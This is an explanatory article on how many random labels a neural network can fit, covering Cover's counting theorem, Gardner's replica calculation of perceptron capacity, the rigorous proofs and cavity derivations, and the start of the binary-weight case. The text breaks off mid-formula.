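# How Many Random Labels a Neural Network Can Fit: Gardner Capacity and the Thresholds of Gradient Training

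## The question and its simplest case: one neuron and random labels

An artificial neural network is a function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, usually in many small steps, until the outputs match a set of examples. A network's storage capacity is the largest number of examples per weight that it can match exactly when each example's correct answer, or label, is chosen by a coin toss. Engineers and mathematicians studied the capacity of single artificial neurons in the 1960s. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner found a way to compute, for a much wider range of cases, the share of weight settings that fit the data, and capacity became a standard topic in statistical physics. Interest revived in the 2010s, when experiments showed that large image classifiers can fit randomly assigned labels almost perfectly.

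A large network can fit almost every random labeling until the number of examples per weight reaches a critical value, and just above that value it can fit almost none. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest. It often fails to find a perfect fit even when the number of examples per weight is well below the critical value, and much of the theory is an attempt to explain this gap.

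### The set-up

The simplest network is a single neuron, the perceptron. It takes N input numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, adds the products, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. The weight vector w defines a hyperplane, a flat surface of dimension N−1 that passes through the origin. The output depends only on which side of the hyperplane the input lies. Many versions also add a constant, the bias, to the total. The theory can usually leave the bias out because it is one more weight, attached to an input that always equals 1.

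A pattern is an input vector x together with its label y, which is +1 or −1. In the basic model, each entry of x is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two labels are equally likely. With P patterns and N weights, the load is α = P/N. A weight vector w classifies a pattern correctly when y(w·x) is positive, and the training error is the fraction of patterns it misclassifies. Physicists often treat the number of misclassified patterns as an energy, as *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) does. The solution space, which is the set of weight vectors that classify every pattern correctly, is then the set of states with zero energy.

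One can also require each pattern's signed distance from the hyperplane, y(w·x)/‖w‖, to be at least some margin κ. This distance is negative if the pattern is misclassified. For a weight vector chosen without looking at the data, it follows a standard normal distribution, so about 16% of patterns would meet κ = 1 by chance. Setting κ = 0 requires only that every pattern be on the correct side, and a negative κ allows patterns to be on the wrong side by a distance of up to |κ|.

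Random labels are the right test for this purpose because they contain no rule. A network that classifies photographs correctly may have plenty of weights, or it may have found a regularity that makes the task easy, and the training error alone cannot distinguish the two. With random labels, a perfect fit reflects only the network's capacity. The theory lets P and N grow together at a fixed load α. In that limit, random differences between data sets become negligible, and the answer depends only on α and κ.

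### Cover's count

There are 2^P ways to assign binary labels to P fixed inputs. How many of these labelings can a perceptron produce? Thomas Cover published the answer in 1965, but his report for the US Air Force, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), already contained the argument. He credited the geometric proof to the earlier mathematician Ludwig Schläfli and listed several people who had applied it to perceptrons before him.

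The argument requires the inputs to be in general position, meaning that any N of them are linearly independent. Inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution satisfy this with probability one. Let C(P,N) be the number of labelings of P such inputs that some hyperplane through the origin separates. Suppose we start with any one of these separable labelings and add one more input, x′.

Suppose first that some hyperplane separates the old inputs correctly and passes through x′. Tilting it slightly one way puts x′ on the positive side, and tilting it the other way puts x′ on the negative side. None of the old inputs lies on the hyperplane, so a small enough tilt keeps each one on its original side. The old labeling therefore extends to two new ones.

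Suppose instead that no separating hyperplane passes through x′. Then x′ lies on the same side of all of them. If it lay on opposite sides of two, we could move one gradually into the other while keeping the old inputs correctly separated, and the moving hyperplane would have to cross x′ along the way. The old labeling therefore extends in only one way.

So the new total equals the old total plus the number of old labelings that a hyperplane through x′ can separate. Passing through x′ imposes one linear equation on the weights. It removes one dimension, and what remains is the same problem with the P old inputs projected into N−1 dimensions. Hence

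C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1),

with C(1,N) = 2 whenever N is at least 1, since a single input can take either label, and C(P,0) = 0. For three inputs in the plane this gives C(3,2) = C(2,2) + C(2,1) = 4 + 2 = 6 of the 8 labelings.

Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, solve the recurrence by counting paths. Going back from P inputs to one takes P−1 steps, and each step either keeps the dimension or lowers it by one. The number of paths that lower it exactly k times is the binomial coefficient binom(P−1, k), the number of ways to choose k items out of P−1. Each path contributes 2 as long as at least one dimension survives. So

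C(P, N) = 2 × [binom(P−1, 0) + binom(P−1, 1) + … + binom(P−1, N−1)].

Dividing the count by 2^P gives the fraction of labelings that a perceptron can produce, which equals the probability that P−1 fair coin flips give at most N−1 heads. In the recurrence, this division makes each pattern after the first act as a coin flip, where heads reduces the dimension by one. Cover used the same coin flips to describe a training set that grows one random pattern at a time until no hyperplane separates it. The size of the last separable set has the same distribution as the number of flips needed to get the Nth head, and its mean and median are both 2N.

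### Two patterns per weight

With N = 5 and P = 10, the fraction of labelings the neuron can fit is the probability that nine fair coin flips give at most four heads. By symmetry this is exactly half, and the formula gives the same result: 2 × (1 + 9 + 36 + 84 + 126) = 512 of the 1,024 labelings. By the same symmetry, the fraction is half at P = 2N for any N, but how fast it changes on either side of that point depends on N.

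| Weights N | Separable at P = 1.8N | At P = 2N | At P = 2.2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 50% | 38% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9999% | 50% | 0.001% |

With N = 1,000 weights, the neuron can fit all but about one labeling in a million at a load of 1.8, but only about one in a hundred thousand at a load of 2.2. The transition is this sharp because the number of heads in P−1 coin flips typically differs from its average by about √P/2, which becomes a smaller share of P as P grows. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) approximates the binomial sum with a bell curve. This approximation implies that the separable fraction falls from about 84% to about 16% as the load rises from 2 − √(2/N) to 2 + √(2/N). That range extends 0.14 on either side of 2 for a hundred weights, and 0.0014 for a million.

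Far from the threshold, either almost all labelings are separable or almost none are. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* calculates that for 250 random points in 200 dimensions, a load of 1.25, the fraction of labelings that no hyperplane can separate is about 4 × 10⁻²³. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that with more than (2+ε)N points, for any fixed ε > 0, the probability that a random labeling is separable shrinks exponentially in N. With fewer than (2−ε)N points in general position, the probability that it is not separable also shrinks exponentially, a result that *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (2016) traces to Cover's era. The threshold is therefore sharp, meaning that in the limit of large N the separable fraction jumps from one to zero at a single load. For the perceptron with κ = 0, this capacity is α_c = 2.

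At finite size there is no jump, so capacity has to be defined by convention. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) uses the common one, the largest P for which at least half the labelings are learnable. The transition narrows as size grows, so a different cut-off, such as 10% or 90%, would give the same capacity in the limit.

The value 2 depends on the two labels being equally likely. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved a sharp transition between separable and inseparable data for Gaussian inputs, covering unbalanced labels and labels that depend on the inputs. For balanced random labels, their result gives Cover's threshold. For random labels split 90 to 10, a neuron with a bias can separate the patterns once it has 0.255 weights per pattern, a capacity of about 3.9 patterns per weight.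 The bias can put nearly every pattern on the majority side, leaving the weights to fit the minority. In their simulations, with 4,000 patterns and 50 random data sets per setting, the change occurred between 0.24 and 0.28 weights per pattern, consistent with the predicted 0.255.

Fitting random labels also often fails to determine how the neuron will label new inputs. Cover called a new input ambiguous if one hyperplane that fits the training set labels it +1 and another labels it −1. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) restates the limiting result that, for a separable labeling picked at random, the probability that a new input is ambiguous tends to 1 at every load α up to 2 and to 1/(α−1) at higher loads. At a load of 3, where separable labelings are extremely rare, half of new inputs are still ambiguous. Cover remarked that the intuition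 that "a large number" of training patterns determines the response is misleading for random assignments. In this part of the analysis, he explicitly set aside how a training algorithm picks among the hyperplanes that fit.

### Regression and the VC dimension

Two other numbers often appear where capacity should, and both equal one pattern per weight.

Regression has a lower threshold than classification. Suppose the neuron is trained to make its raw total w·x equal the label exactly, by minimizing the squared difference, rather than only to get the sign right. Each pattern then imposes an equation, w·x = y. P equations in N unknowns have a solution when P ≤ N and the inputs are in general position, but with even one more equation, random data almost surely have none. The regression threshold is therefore α = 1. Classification can go further because each pattern imposes only an inequality,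 which allows half of the weight space, while an equation allows only a hyperplane. In linear regression, this load is called the interpolation threshold. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) lists it as the counterpart of a phase transition, marked by a diverging variance of the fitted model.

The other number is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which learning theory uses to bound how far the error on new data can exceed the training error. It is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that the model can label them in every possible way. For a perceptron with N weights, it equals N. Häberle and Bölcskei call the VC dimension an existential threshold and Cover's capacity a universal one, since capacity concerns most labelings of almost every data set.

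A perceptron with N weights and N+1 patterns shows how much that difference matters. Cover's formula gives a separable fraction of 1 − 2^(−N), so exactly two labelings are not separable. With N = 100, those are two out of about 2.5 × 10³⁰, but they are enough to limit the VC dimension to 100. The textbook example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A neuron with two inputs and a bias has three weights, and the four input combinations are in general position, so it can separate 14 of the 16 labelings. The other two are exclusive-or and its negation.

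The two notions are easy to confuse. *On the capacity of neural networks*, a university thesis (Cruciani, 2022), defines capacity as the largest load at which every labeling is solvable and reports the value 2, although that definition, taken literally, gives 1.

### Existence, efficient search and gradient descent

Cover's theorem settles whether a solution exists. It gives no method for finding one, and it does not determine what gradient descent will do. These are separate questions, and each can have its own threshold:

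- Does any setting of the weights fit all the patterns? The load at which the answer changes is the capacity.
- Can an efficient algorithm, one whose running time grows like a power of N instead of exponentially, find such a setting? That load is the algorithmic threshold.
- Does gradient descent from a random start find one? That load is the gradient-descent threshold.

The algorithmic threshold cannot exceed the capacity, because no algorithm can find a solution that does not exist. Gradient descent run for a reasonable time is an efficient algorithm, so its threshold cannot exceed the algorithmic threshold.

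For the perceptron with κ = 0, all three can occur at the same load. Separating the patterns means satisfying a set of linear inequalities in the weights. Linear programming efficiently finds a solution or shows that none exists, and Candès and Sur used it in their simulations. The perceptron's original training rule also works. It goes through the patterns and adds y·x to the weights at each mistake. Cover cites the theorem that this rule stops after finitely many corrections whenever a separating hyperplane exists, though it can need many corrections when the margin is small.

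Gradient descent also succeeds with a suitable loss, the function that training lowers. One example is the logistic loss, the sum of log(1 + exp(−y(w·x))) over the patterns. If a separating w exists, scaling it up drives every term toward zero, so no finite w minimizes the loss. The loss is also convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and with small steps it drives the loss toward zero. A misclassified pattern contributes at least log 2, so once the total drops below log 2, every pattern is classified correctly.

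With the squared loss, by contrast, no exact fit exists above a load of 1, and gradient descent settles on the weights with the smallest total squared error. For Gaussian inputs and equally likely labels in the large-N limit, the fraction of patterns these weights misclassify is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below −1/√(α−1). At a load of 1.5 that is about 8%, even though a hyperplane that classifies every pattern correctly almost certainly exists. So even for one neuron, the gradient-descent threshold depends on the loss as well as the architecture.

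### How far counting goes

Cover's argument applies whenever the neuron's total is linear in the adjustable weights, so it also covers boundaries that are curved in the original inputs. One can first compute fixed nonlinear features of the input, such as all products of pairs of entries, and feed those to the neuron. The count then holds with N equal to the number of features, if the features are in general position. For instance, adding the product of the two inputs lets one neuron compute exclusive-or. The theorem also applies to a network with a hidden layer, a set of neurons between input and output, as long as training doesn't change the hidden weights. Cover therefore stated the capacity as two patterns per variable weight rather than per input dimension.

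The proof fails when a positive margin is required. The doubling step works because an infinitesimal tilt of the hyperplane is enough to move the new input from one side to the other. If each pattern must lie at least a distance κ from the hyperplane, the tilt must carry the new input across a band of width 2κ, and a tilt that large may push older patterns inside their own margins. Whether a labeling splits in two then depends on actual distances, and hence on the distribution of the inputs, while Cover's count depends only on linear independence. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) credits Gardner's theory with supplying the capacity as a function of κ.

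The recurrence fails for a different reason when the weights are restricted. If every weight must be +1 or −1, the hyperplane cannot be tilted slightly, and the weight vectors whose hyperplanes pass through the new input do not form a smaller copy of the same problem. The recurrence also fails for networks with trained hidden layers. Requiring the decision boundary to pass through a given input no longer gives a linear equation in the weights, so it does not simply remove one dimension. The solutions for a given labeling may also fall into separate pieces, so one solution cannot always be changed gradually into another.

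Rotondo and colleagues note that Cover's method is exact at finite size, while the methods of statistical physics usually need the limit of infinite N. They also note that Cover's method has been hard to extend, and they extend it to groups of related inputs that must share a label. Counting based on independence also does not account for structure in the inputs. Häberle and Bölcskei show that if every input is a combination of only s directions from a longer fixed list, the capacity of a linear classifier is 2s patterns, however many weights it has.

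Cover's count also ignores how much of the weight space solves each labeling. In Schläfli's version of the theorem, each input defines a hyperplane through the origin of weight space. P of these hyperplanes divide the space into exactly C(P,N) cones, one for each separable labeling, and each cone is the solution space of its labeling. A cone one degree wide counts the same as one that fills a quarter of the space. Gardner's calculation is instead based on the size of the cone for a typical random labeling and how it shrinks as the load increases.

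## Gardner's calculation: measuring the volume of weights that fit

The capacity is the load at which the cone of weights that fit a typical random labeling shrinks to nothing. Requiring a positive margin κ only narrows the cone, so Gardner's calculation of its size gives the capacity for every κ ≥ 0.

Gardner was studying associative memories, networks in which every neuron connects to every other and which hold a set of activity patterns as stable states. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, explains how this problem reduces to the perceptron. A stored pattern is stable if the total input to each neuron has the same sign as that neuron's state. If the weights into one neuron are independent of the weights into the others, these conditions split into N separate problems, each a perceptron with random inputs and random labels. A larger margin lets the network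 recover a stored pattern from a more distorted version of it. In a short first paper, Gardner (1987) calculated the maximum capacity for patterns whose entries lean toward +1 or −1 and found that it increases with the bias. Two papers in 1988, the second written with Bernard Derrida, set out the method in full.

### The Gardner volume

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes none of the neuron's outputs, so we can fix the length of w at √N, which makes a typical weight about 1 in size. The allowed weight vectors then form a sphere, and physicists call this model the spherical perceptron. The signed distance of pattern μ from the hyperplane, also known as its stability, becomes

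Δ_μ = y_μ(w·x_μ)/√N.

The Gardner volume V is the fraction of the sphere on which every pattern has a stability of at least κ:

V = ∫ dμ(w) Θ(Δ_1 − κ) Θ(Δ_2 − κ) … Θ(Δ_P − κ).

Here dμ(w) is the uniform measure on the sphere, normalized to a total of 1, and the step function Θ equals 1 when its argument is positive and 0 when it is negative. The product is therefore 1 if w fits all the patterns and 0 otherwise.

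Each new pattern cuts away part of the sphere. With κ = 0, the first pattern removes exactly half. With P = αN patterns, V becomes exponentially small in N, so the useful quantity is the entropy, (1/N) ln V, which measures how fast V shrinks per weight. *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues, 2025) defines the capacity α_c by this rate. Below α_c, the volume shrinks exponentially and the entropy is finite and negative. Above α_c, the volume vanishes faster than any exponential and the entropy is minus infinity.

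### Why the logarithm has to be averaged

V depends on the random data. For a fixed w, the stabilities of different patterns are independent standard normal variables, so the average of V over data sets is H(κ)^P, where H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x.

For κ = 0 this is 2^(−P), which cannot be used to find the capacity. For any set of inputs, the cones for the 2^P labelings divide up the whole sphere, so their mean share is exactly 2^(−P). This holds at a load of 1 and also at a load of 3, where almost every labeling has no solution.

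The average of V can be far larger than its typical value because V is a product of many random factors. Suppose each new pattern leaves either 90% or 10% of the remaining solutions, with equal probability. The mean factor is 0.5, so after 100 patterns the mean volume is 0.5^100, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. But a typical run has about fifty factors of each kind, which multiply to 0.3^100, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵³. Rare runs with far more 90% factors than 10% factors account for nearly all of the mean.

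The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a sum of many random terms stays close to its average. Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, therefore takes the typical volume to be e^(Nφ), where φ is the average of (1/N) ln V over data sets. Physicists call φ a quenched average and the logarithm of the average volume an annealed one. By Jensen's inequality, the annealed value is never lower than the quenched one, so the easier annealed calculation still gives an upper bound.

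### Replicas and overlaps

Averaging a logarithm directly is hard. The replica method starts from an identity that replaces the logarithm with a power:

ln V = limit of (V^n − 1)/n as n goes to 0.

For example, with V = 0.01 and n = 0.001, (V^n − 1)/n is −4.595, and ln V is −4.605. The method is to compute the average of V^n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, find a formula for it in terms of n, and then set n to zero.

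For a whole number n, V^n has a concrete meaning. It is the probability that n weight vectors, drawn independently from the sphere, all fit the same data. These n vectors are the replicas. To average over the data, hold the replicas fixed and draw one random pattern. Its stabilities for the n replicas are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance between those of replicas a and b is

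q_ab = (w_a·w_b)/N.

This is the overlap, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. Thus p(Q), the probability that all n replicas fit the pattern, depends on the replicas only through Q, the n × n matrix of their overlaps, which has ones on its diagonal. Since the patterns are independent, the probability that the replicas fit all P of them is p(Q)^P.

It remains to find how common each overlap matrix is among vectors drawn at random from the sphere. To leading order in N the answer is (det Q)^(N/2). With two replicas, det Q is 1 − q². If the first vector is fixed, the second must lie on a slice of the sphere whose radius is √(1 − q²) times the full radius. The area of that slice scales roughly as the Nth power of its radius, which gives (1 − q²)^(N/2). Putting the two parts together,

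average of V^n ≈ ∫ dQ exp{ N [ ½ ln det Q + α ln p(Q) ] }.

The original average coupled N weights and P patterns. The exponent is now N times a bracket that depends only on a small matrix, so for large N a stationary point of the bracket determines the integral. Malatesta notes that separating the weights from the patterns makes the replicas, which were independent at the start, interact.

Two parts of this procedure lack a mathematical justification. A formula known only at positive whole numbers n can be extended to n = 0 in more than one way. The calculation also lets N go to infinity before n goes to zero, although the identity requires the opposite order.

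### One overlap for every pair

Continuing to n = 0 requires a form for Q that makes sense when n is not a whole number. The simplest guess, called the replica-symmetric assumption, gives every pair of replicas the same overlap q and reduces both terms to ordinary formulas.

The determinant comes first. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and q everywhere else has the eigenvalue 1 − q repeated n − 1 times and the eigenvalue 1 + (n − 1)q once. So

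ln det Q = n ln(1 − q) + ln(1 + nq/(1 − q)).

Dividing by n and letting n go to zero leaves ln(1 − q) + q/(1 − q), and the entropy contains half of this.

For the other term, n Gaussian variables that share the covariance q can be built as √q t + √(1 − q) z_a, where t is common to all the replicas and each z_a belongs to one of them. Once t is fixed, the replicas are independent, and each meets the margin with probability H((κ − √q t)/√(1 − q)). The distribution of t is symmetric, so its sign can be flipped, and

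p(Q) = ∫ Dt [H((κ + √q t)/√(1 − q))]^n,

where ∫ Dt means an average over a standard normal t. For small n, H^n is close to 1 + n ln H. The logarithm of p(Q), divided by n, therefore tends to the average of ln H. The replica-symmetric entropy is

φ = min over q of { α ∫ Dt ln H((κ + √q t)/√(1 − q)) + ½ ln(1 − q) + q/(2(1 − q)) }.

Integrals like this are normally dominated by a maximum. A minimum appears here because Q has n(n − 1)/2 separate overlaps, and this number is negative when n is between 0 and 1, which exchanges maxima and minima.

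The first part of the expression comes from the patterns and falls as q increases. The second part, ½ ln(1 − q) + q/(2(1 − q)), comes from the geometry of the sphere and rises from 0 toward infinity. At q = 0 the expression equals the annealed value, α ln H(κ). The minimum lies at some positive q and is therefore lower, as Jensen's inequality implies.

The value of q at the minimum is the typical overlap between two weight vectors drawn at random from the solution space. At κ = 0, the point q = 0.5 is easy to check by hand. The argument of H is then just t, so H(t) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and its logarithm averages exactly −1. Solving numerically for a zero derivative gives a load of 0.84 at this point. The entropy there is −0.84 − 0.35 + 0.50 = −0.69, while the annealed value is −0.58.

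| Load α (κ = 0) | Overlap q | Angle between typical solutions | Entropy | Annealed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 0.84 | 0.5 | 60° | −0.69 | −0.58 |
| 1.45 | 0.8 | 37° | −1.49 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0° | −∞ | −1.39 |

With 100 weights and 84 patterns, the difference of about 0.1 per weight makes the typical solution space tens of thousands of times smaller than the average one. Malatesta shows that the solution space also narrows when the load stays fixed and the required margin increases. Solutions with a larger margin are exponentially rarer and lie closer together.

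### The volume closes

As the load grows, the solution space shrinks toward a single point, so q tends to 1. Taking this limit in the entropy formula gives the capacity.

Write δ = 1 − q and let δ become small. The geometric part is then approximately 1/(2δ). In the pattern part, the argument of H is close to (κ + t)/√δ, which is very large in size. If κ + t is negative, H is almost 1 and its logarithm contributes nothing. If κ + t is positive, the tail of the normal distribution gives ln H ≈ −(κ + t)²/(2δ). The leading part of the whole expression is therefore

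(1/(2δ)) × [ 1 − α ∫ from −κ to ∞ of Dt (t + κ)² ].

While the bracket is positive, the expression rises to plus infinity as q approaches 1, so the minimum stays at some q below 1 and the entropy is finite. Once the bracket is negative, the expression falls to minus infinity and the volume closes. The change happens when the bracket is zero, and this gives Gardner's formula:

1/α_c(κ) = ∫ from −κ to ∞ of Dt (t + κ)² = κ G(κ) + (1 + κ²) H(−κ),

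where G is the standard normal density. For κ = 0 the integral covers half of a symmetric distribution whose mean square is 1. It equals ½, and the capacity is 2, in agreement with Cover. For κ = 0.5 the sum is 0.176 + 0.864 = 1.040, and for κ = 1 it is 0.242 + 1.683 = 1.925.

| Margin κ | 1/α_c | Capacity α_c | 1/(1 + κ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.040 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.925 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
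| 2 | 4.994 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Requiring a margin of one half, which is half the typical distance of a random pattern from a random hyperplane, reduces the neuron's capacity by more than half. For large κ, the lower limit of the integral hardly matters, and the capacity approaches 1/(1 + κ²), or roughly 1/κ².

Simple geometry gives the same law. When there are far fewer patterns than weights, the input vectors are nearly perpendicular, with lengths of about √N. The best w points along the sum of the vectors y_μx_μ. Every pattern then lies on the correct side of the hyperplane perpendicular to w, at a distance of about √(N/P) = 1/√α, so a margin of κ is possible up to a load of about 1/κ².

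Solving the formula for the margin gives the largest margin that any hyperplane achieves at a given load. It is about 0.47 with as many patterns as weights, and about 3 with ten weights per pattern. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, finds this largest margin for a particular data set.

The expansion also shows how quickly the solutions merge near capacity. At κ = 0, 1 − q is approximately (2 − α)/4 there. At a load of α = 1.96, the overlap q is about 0.99, so two typical solutions are about 8 degrees apart.

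### Why one overlap is enough

The replica-symmetric assumption would fail if the solutions formed separate groups, because two solutions from the same group would overlap more than two from different groups. This can't happen when κ is zero or more, because the solution space is then convex, meaning that the shortest arc on the sphere between any two solutions consists entirely of solutions.

To see this, take two solutions and any point on the straight line between them. Stabilities are linear in the weights, so each stability at this point is a weighted average of its values at the two solutions, and is therefore at least κ. The point lies inside the sphere, because a straight line between two points of a sphere passes through the interior. Scaling the vector back to length √N multiplies every stability by a factor greater than 1. If κ is zero or positive, every stability stays at least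 κ, so the rescaled vector is a solution. If κ is −0.5 and the factor is 2, a stability of −0.4 becomes −0.8, so the rescaled vector is not a solution. The argument therefore fails exactly when κ is negative. Replica symmetry breaking, in which typical pairs of solutions have a spread of overlaps, then becomes possible.

The replica calculation can be carried out without convexity. Benatti and colleagues replaced the perceptron's sign function with an oscillating output and calculated a capacity that grows without limit as the oscillation becomes faster. They too assumed a single overlap, but convexity doesn't justify that assumption here, because the weights that fit one pattern form many separate bands.

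### The proof

Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi rigorously established the replica result for κ ≥ 0. They announced the proof in *On the Volume of the Intersection of a Sphere with Random Half Spaces* (2001) and published it in full in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem* (2003). For inputs with random entries of +1 or −1, they prove that (1/N) ln V stops depending on the particular data set in the limit of large N with P/N approaching α. Its average converges to the replica-symmetric entropy given above when α < α_c(κ) and goes to minus infinity when α > α_c(κ).

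At any finite N there is some chance that V is exactly zero, for example because two patterns are exact opposites, and then ln V is undefined. The theorem is therefore stated for the larger of V and e^(−MN), where M is a large constant.

The proof has three steps, and the first uses convexity. The Brunn–Minkowski theorem implies that when parallel hyperplanes slice a convex body, the logarithm of a slice's volume is a concave function of the slice's position. As the hyperplane moves through the body, the volume of the slice can therefore rise and then fall, but it can't rise again. From this, Shcherbina and Tirozzi prove that the solutions spread only a bounded amount along any fixed direction, although the weight vectors have length √N. As a result, correlations between different weights are negligible on average, and the overlap between two random solutions is almost always close to a single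 value q.

The second step derives the equations for q. The hard step function Θ makes this difficult, so the authors replace it with a smooth function that is small, but never zero, on the wrong side of the margin. They then use the cavity method, explained in the next part of this section. The third step sharpens the smooth function back into a step. It is fairly simple to prove that the entropy is at most the replica value, but proving that it is at least that value was, to the authors' surprise, the hardest part technically.

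Physicists had expected the result, but proofs of this kind were rare. Shcherbina and Tirozzi describe theirs as one of the first complete solutions of a problem from the theory of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. For two better-known spin-glass models, the replica-symmetric solution holds only in part of the parameter range. Mathematicians had solved Gardner and Derrida's extension, which allows some patterns to violate the margin, only for small loads.

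The later paper *Another look at the Gardner problem* (Stojnic, 2013) derives the capacity without computing the volume. It considers a w of length 1 and a vector of P non-negative multipliers, also of length 1, that put emphasis on the patterns w misses. A solution exists if some w keeps the weighted sum of the shortfalls from being positive for every choice of multipliers. The random numbers in this problem form a P × N matrix. A comparison inequality for Gaussian variables lets Stojnic replace the matrix with two independent random vectors, one with P entries and one with N.

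The simpler contest reduces to comparing the lengths of two vectors. The first has N entries and a length of about √N. The second has P entries, and replacing each entry t with max(t + κ, 0) gives it a length of about √(P ∫ Dt (t + κ)²), where the integral runs over t > −κ. If the second length is greater, the probability that no solution exists approaches 1 exponentially fast in N. Setting the two lengths equal gives Gardner's formula. The matching proof that solutions exist below this load exchanges the order of the two players, which requires convexity and therefore a nonnegative margin.

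### The cavity method

Mézard obtained Gardner's result in 1989 without replicas, using the cavity method, which compares a large system with one that is slightly larger. The name comes from magnetic models, where one removes a single element and studies the force that the others exert on the empty place. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) explains why the removal helps. In the full system, the other elements have already reacted to this one, so their contributions to the force are correlated. When the element is absent, the states of the others do not depend on its connections, and the sum of their many contributions is close to Gaussian.

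For the perceptron, the first step is to add one pattern. The existing solutions were not chosen to fit it, so its stability over the solution space is Gaussian with mean h and variance 1 − q, where h varies between patterns with variance q. A fraction H((κ − h)/√(1 − q)) of the old solutions also fit the new pattern. The average logarithm of this fraction is the integral in the first term of the entropy. That term, which the replica calculation gave as a limit at n = 0, is the average loss of ln V per pattern.

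At κ = 0 and a load of 0.84, where q is 0.5, the share of the volume that survives a new pattern is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Its mean is one half, as the cone argument implies, but the mean of its logarithm is −1, so a new pattern typically multiplies the volume by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. At a load of 1.45, the typical factor is about 0.16.

The second step adds one weight. This shifts each pattern's stability by an amount of order 1/√N, which matters only for patterns already very close to the margin. The number and positions of these patterns determine the distribution of the new weight, and therefore q. Since the first step took q as given, the two steps form a closed set of equations, which Mézard solves for q.

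In Mézard's cavity derivation, the replica-symmetric assumption means that different weights vary almost independently of one another across the solution space, and that the stabilities of different patterns do too. Both hypotheses hold when the solutions form a single group, and Shcherbina and Tirozzi's first step proves the first for convex problems. The cavity method also handles any distribution of weights, counts solutions that violate some of the patterns, and gives equations for one particular data set as well as for the average. Mézard considered the cavity and replica methods complementary, with replicas more compact and perhaps more systematic.

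If one wants only the capacity, a much shorter version is enough. Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, start from the hyperplane with the largest margin, the last solution left when the volume closes. Its weight vector is a sum over patterns,

w = (1/√N) × (λ_1 y_1 x_1 + … + λ_P y_P x_P),

where each coefficient λ is zero or positive, and is positive only for patterns that lie exactly at the margin.

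Suppose the coefficients λ are independent of the data, although they are not. Since the mean square of the weights is 1, the mean square of λ must be 1/α. The stability of a pattern is then its own contribution λ plus a standard normal variable η from all the other patterns. If η exceeds κ, λ is zero. Otherwise λ equals κ − η, which brings the stability up to κ. Setting the mean square of λ equal to 1/α gives Gardner's formula.

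The independence assumption leads to a contradiction. The conditions on λ also give the squared length of w exactly, which makes α times κ times the mean of λ equal to 1. But under the independence assumption, this product is about 0.56 at κ = 1.

Clark and Sompolinsky resolve the contradiction by adding one pattern and one weight and tracking how the rest of the system responds. Adding a pattern with coefficient λ shifts the other weights, so the pattern's stability rises by Sλ instead of λ. The factor S divides every coefficient and multiplies each new weight, so it cancels from the capacity formula. It remains in the second formula, where its correct value at κ = 1 is 0.56, which makes the product 1 as required.

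Clark and Sompolinsky find that the response factor S equals 1 minus the number of patterns per weight that lie exactly at the margin. At κ = 1, about 84% of the patterns lie there, or 0.44 per weight. As κ falls to zero, this share drops to one half but the capacity rises to 2N patterns, so N patterns lie on the decision boundary and S goes to zero.

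## Weights restricted to plus or minus one

If each weight can only be +1 or −1, the allowed weight vectors are the 2^N corners of a cube instead of the points of a sphere. Physicists call this neuron the binary perceptron, or the Ising perceptron after a model of magnets whose elements point either up or down. The patterns are the same as before, and the load is α = P/N, where N is the number of binary weights.

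For weights on the sphere, the capacity was the load at which the solution space shrinks to a point and the overlap q between typical solutions reaches 1. This criterion fails for weights of plus or minus one, because the number of solutions is a whole number and can drop to zero while the last solutions are still far apart.

### One bit per weight at most

For a fixed set of P patterns, each weight vector produces exactly one labeling, so N binary weights can produce at most 2^N of the 2^P possible labelings. With ten more patterns than weights, fewer than one labeling in a thousand has a solution. The capacity therefore cannot exceed 1.

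The expected number of solutions gives the same bound. At κ = 0, a given weight vector fits each random pattern with probability one half, so the expected number of solutions is 2^N × 2^(−P) = 2^(N(1−α)). The probability that a solution exists is at most this number, which goes to zero as N grows if the load α is above 1. Mathematicians call this the first-moment bound.

A random labeling of P patterns contains P bits of information, and N binary weights hold N bits, so the load α is the number of bits stored per one-bit weight. Cover's neuron stores two labels per weight, but each of its weights is a real number that may take many bits to write down.

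The true capacity of the binary perceptron is about 0.833, so roughly a sixth of the weights' information content goes unused. At a load of 0.9, labelings have 2^(0.1N) solutions on average, but in a large network almost every labeling has none, because nearly all the weight vectors produce the same tiny minority of labelings.

### Where the entropy reaches zero

The replica calculation carries over with one change: the sum over corners of the cube replaces the integral over the sphere. If every pair of replicas has the same overlap q, the entropy, now the logarithm of the number of solutions divided by N, is

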